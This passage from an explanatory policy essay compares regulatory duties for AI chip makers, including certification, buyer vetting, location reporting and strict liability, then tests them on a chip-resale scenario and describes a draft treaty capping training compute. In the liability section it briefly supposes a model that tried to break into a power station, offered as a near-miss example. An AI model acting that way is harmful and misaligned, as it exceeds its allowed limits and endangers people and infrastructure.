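This is the only one of the five that matches what people usually mean by testing a chip for safety. It covers failures, including security flaws, and leaves misuse to other rules.

Qualified testers would probably be scarce at first. Much of the published work on silent faults comes from Google, Meta, ByteDance and Nvidia, which all make chips or buy them in huge numbers. An independent laboratory would have to hire people from such companies or begin with weaker tests. If a law required full certification next year, new products might wait months for testing, or inexperienced laboratories might approve chips they didn't understand. A safer law would start with the best-selling chips and require data centres to share their fault records, since a laboratory can learn from the records without owning thousands of chips.

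The safe harbour should protect chip makers only from fines. A patient whose tumour went unnoticed because of a faulty chip should still be able to sue, just as a driver can sue over bad brakes in a car that passed inspection.

#### Stated assumptions of use

The car industry's method could work if the conditions are specific enough for an auditor to check, such as requiring that an outside evaluator has tested the model or that the developer has published a safety framework. Suleyman's proposal is a kind of assumption of use, but an auditor can't check whether a buyer is being ethical.

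Resale complicates this because a buyer of second-hand chips may never see the manual and has no contract with the maker. The law would have to make each seller pass on the manual and tell the maker who the new owner is. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, so the paperwork for each chip would eventually end.

#### Buyer vetting

Chip makers already do much of this for exports, and a safety duty would extend it to domestic buyers and add questions about dangerous models. The seller could ask a developer in Ohio for its safety framework as well as its power contract. Letting the industry set its own standard would be a mistake. The tugboat case is a good precedent here, because a company shouldn't be able to defend a careless sale by showing that its two rivals were just as careless.

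The checks have to continue after delivery because a buyer could resell the computers before setting them up. Huang explained that computers with Nvidia's chips often stay in boxes at a data centre for weeks or months, The Korea Times reports. An inspector who looked only at the working machines would not know that the resold ones had been there.

The threshold would also go out of date. Developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a model with some dangerous ability takes 32,000 chips and 90 days to train today, then after *t* years:

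chips needed = 32,000 ÷ 3^*t*

That gives about 10,700 chips after one year, 3,600 after two and 1,200 after three, even if chips don't get faster. A threshold of 1,000 chips looks very cautious now, but it might be about right in three years and too high in four. The estimate is an average, and progress can be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, saved about two years' worth of computation by itself.

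A regulator could lower the threshold every year, but over time it would have to vet universities and small companies. Basing the rule on what the model can do would make more sense, but as Scher and colleagues point out, nobody can predict this confidently before training, and the chip maker has to decide even earlier.

If only American sellers had to vet buyers, a developer could also avoid vetting by buying from a foreign supplier. A legislature could partly close this gap by applying the duty to anyone who installs a large number of AI chips in the country, whoever made them. But it could do little about a data centre abroad that used Huawei's chips.

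#### Built-in reporting

This duty is the closest to becoming law, at least as it applies to chip location. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defence bill, according to people who spoke to Eastland. Congress still has to pass the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved by 42 votes to 0 in March included a safe harbour that would have accepted companies' existing security practices as a chip security mechanism, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That keeps compliance costs low, but it could reward companies for what they were already doing. Nvidia, for example, now requires some overseas customers to install its monitoring software but hasn't disclosed any penalty for those that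 don't, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

The bill would also require chip makers to share credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A safety law could apply nearly the same rule to credible information that a buyer was planning critical harm. Unlike monitoring, this would need no new hardware.

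Chips already in use are the main difficulty, because their owners could decline new firmware and still have enough chips for large training runs. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to find existing chips as well as track new ones.

#### Liability with insurance

Weil wants AI developers to be strictly liable for harm, like someone who keeps a tiger or uses dynamite. He thinks negligence law is too narrow. After a car accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, a court might consider whether Nvidia checked a buyer's address, but not whether it should have sold that much computing power to strangers.

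Legislators would probably have to pass a law to make chip makers strictly liable, because courts typically refuse to impose this kind of strict liability on the manufacturer of a dangerous object after it has left the manufacturer's hands, as Van der Merwe and colleagues note. A Rhode Island bill, S0358, moves toward strict liability for developers. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, the bill could make a developer pay for harm to people who never used its AI, even if the developer had been very careful.

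Insurance would turn an unlikely disaster into a regular cost. With the invented numbers above, and ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit:

premium = $100 million ÷ 5 million chips = $20 per chip

An insurance premium of $20 per chip would be surprisingly little for a $31,000 product. The insurance would help to compensate victims, but it might not change anyone's behaviour. If the insurer charged the same premium for every chip, Nvidia would pay as much when it sold to a weather service as when it sold to an empty office. The insurer could reward careful sales only by looking at how well Nvidia had vetted its buyers, so a duty to insure partly depends on a duty to vet buyers.

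If insurers expected worse disasters, with harm averaging $10 billion a year, the premium would rise to $2,000 per chip, or about 6% of the price. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability for developers partly because it takes better account of benefits that go to other people. A weather service's forecasts might save a fishing crew, but Nvidia doesn't get paid for that. If Nvidia had to pay for all the harm its chips contributed to but received only a small part of the benefit, it might charge too much or sell too few. Weil replies that if AI is worth its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for those risks through higher prices.

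They also disagree about what liability can do in the worst cases. The law limits nuclear power companies' liability, which helps them get insurance. Weil thinks this makes sense only if the purpose is compensation, because a company has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond the limit. He wants courts to impose extra damages after near misses instead, when a small incident suggests that a much larger one could easily have happened. That might work for a developer whose model tried to break into a power station, but a court would probably learn little from a model's near miss about the company that sold the chips.

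### Thirty thousand chips, half of them resold

Suppose a chip maker sells 30,000 chips to a well-known compute provider in Texas. A year later, the provider sells 15,000 of them to a dealer, who sells them to a developer in Nevada that no official has heard of. At the speeds assumed earlier, the developer can train a model for 90 days with:

15,000 × 3.1 × 10²¹ ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose a developer does no safety testing, and a criminal uses its model to attack several water companies, doing $500 million of damage. California's law wouldn't treat it as a frontier developer, because its training run was less than half the size that the law covers. The damage is also too small to count as catastrophic under the law. The victims can sue the developer, but it has almost no money.

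**Certified integrity** makes no difference, because all 30,000 chips pass and work as certified. The chip maker would bear some responsibility only if the criminal had got in through a flaw in the chips.

**Stated assumptions** might help if the chip maker wrote in its manual that anyone training a large model must have the model tested, and if the law required the provider and the dealer to pass that instruction on. An inexperienced developer might then pay for a test. A developer that ignored the manual would be easier to sue, but suing would achieve little if it couldn't pay. The chip maker would be in its safe harbour as long as it didn't know the developer had ignored the manual.

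Under **buyer vetting**, the chip maker would rightly approve the first sale, because the compute provider is a real company with a real data centre. If only chip makers have to vet buyers, nobody checks the developer that gets the chips through resale. If the duty also covers resellers, the dealer has to find out who owns the developer and where the chips will go. An honest but careless developer might pass this check, but a regulator would at least have its name before training began and could ask what it was planning.

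**Built-in reporting** would show that 15,000 chips had left Texas and were running in Nevada. If the chips also reported how much they computed, an official could learn within a couple of weeks that somebody was probably training a large model. The official could then call the developer, but unless a law required smaller developers to test their models, the developer could decline to answer and continue training.

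**Liability with insurance** would begin to matter after the attack. If the chip maker had to pay only when it was careless, it would probably pay nothing, since it sold to a respectable customer. Under strict liability, its insurer might pay the whole $500 million, or $100 for each chip sold that year. The chip maker might then try to control resale, perhaps by offering to buy back old chips. That could prevent a later disaster, but it would also let the chip maker keep cheap second-hand chips off the market.

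Vetting and reporting are the only two options under which anyone would have learned about the developer before the attack. Under either, someone would still need the power to make the developer test its model.

### The treaty version

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would provide that power and much more. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a group of countries in stopping anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Before any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors from both countries would have to approve the developer's code and data.

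To enforce this, governments would have to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s within 120 days and bring it under monitoring. The authors chose 16 partly because few individuals own that many. They also wanted to make secret training impractically slow. At half of its peak speed with 8-bit numbers, an H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would take:

10²² ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁵ seconds, or about a week

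10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

Somebody with 16 hidden chips could therefore reach the level that requires approval, but would need about two years to reach the ban.

Inspectors would monitor chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and installation, and production would stop wherever they couldn't do so. They would also monitor memory production. Extending the duty to foundries and memory makers answers the objection about where it should end. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and a broken chip would count as working until someone certified its destruction.

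Inside the data centres, governments could use inspectors, cameras, power measurements and remote off switches built into the chips. They could also slow the connections between chips, which makes training much harder but still allows the chips to run finished models. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to turn those chips off. Inspectors already work inside some private businesses. The American nuclear regulator keeps two at every commercial nuclear power plant, and meat companies can't slaughter animals unless an inspector is present.

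The treaty would probably have prevented the disaster in Nevada. The dealer couldn't have moved 15,000 chips without approval, and the training run would have used 47 times the legal maximum of computation. But a careful developer couldn't have trained a general-purpose model of that size either. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues would allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, and people could keep using existing models.

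Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would be expensive for industry, might leak secrets and could help authoritarian governments. They still support it because they believe superintelligence could kill everyone. Someone who mainly worries about attacks on water companies would probably find the treaty far too drastic. Scher and colleagues also admit that the political will for it doesn't exist yet, and suggest building up to it in stages.

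Finding the chips would be difficult too. According to the treaty proposal, intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100s, but it is uncertain whether they could locate those with 1,000, and finding groups of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Even if the search succeeded completely, a criminal running a stolen model on eight chips would be below the limit. The treaty concentrates on training because controlling what people do with finished models would require even more intrusive monitoring.
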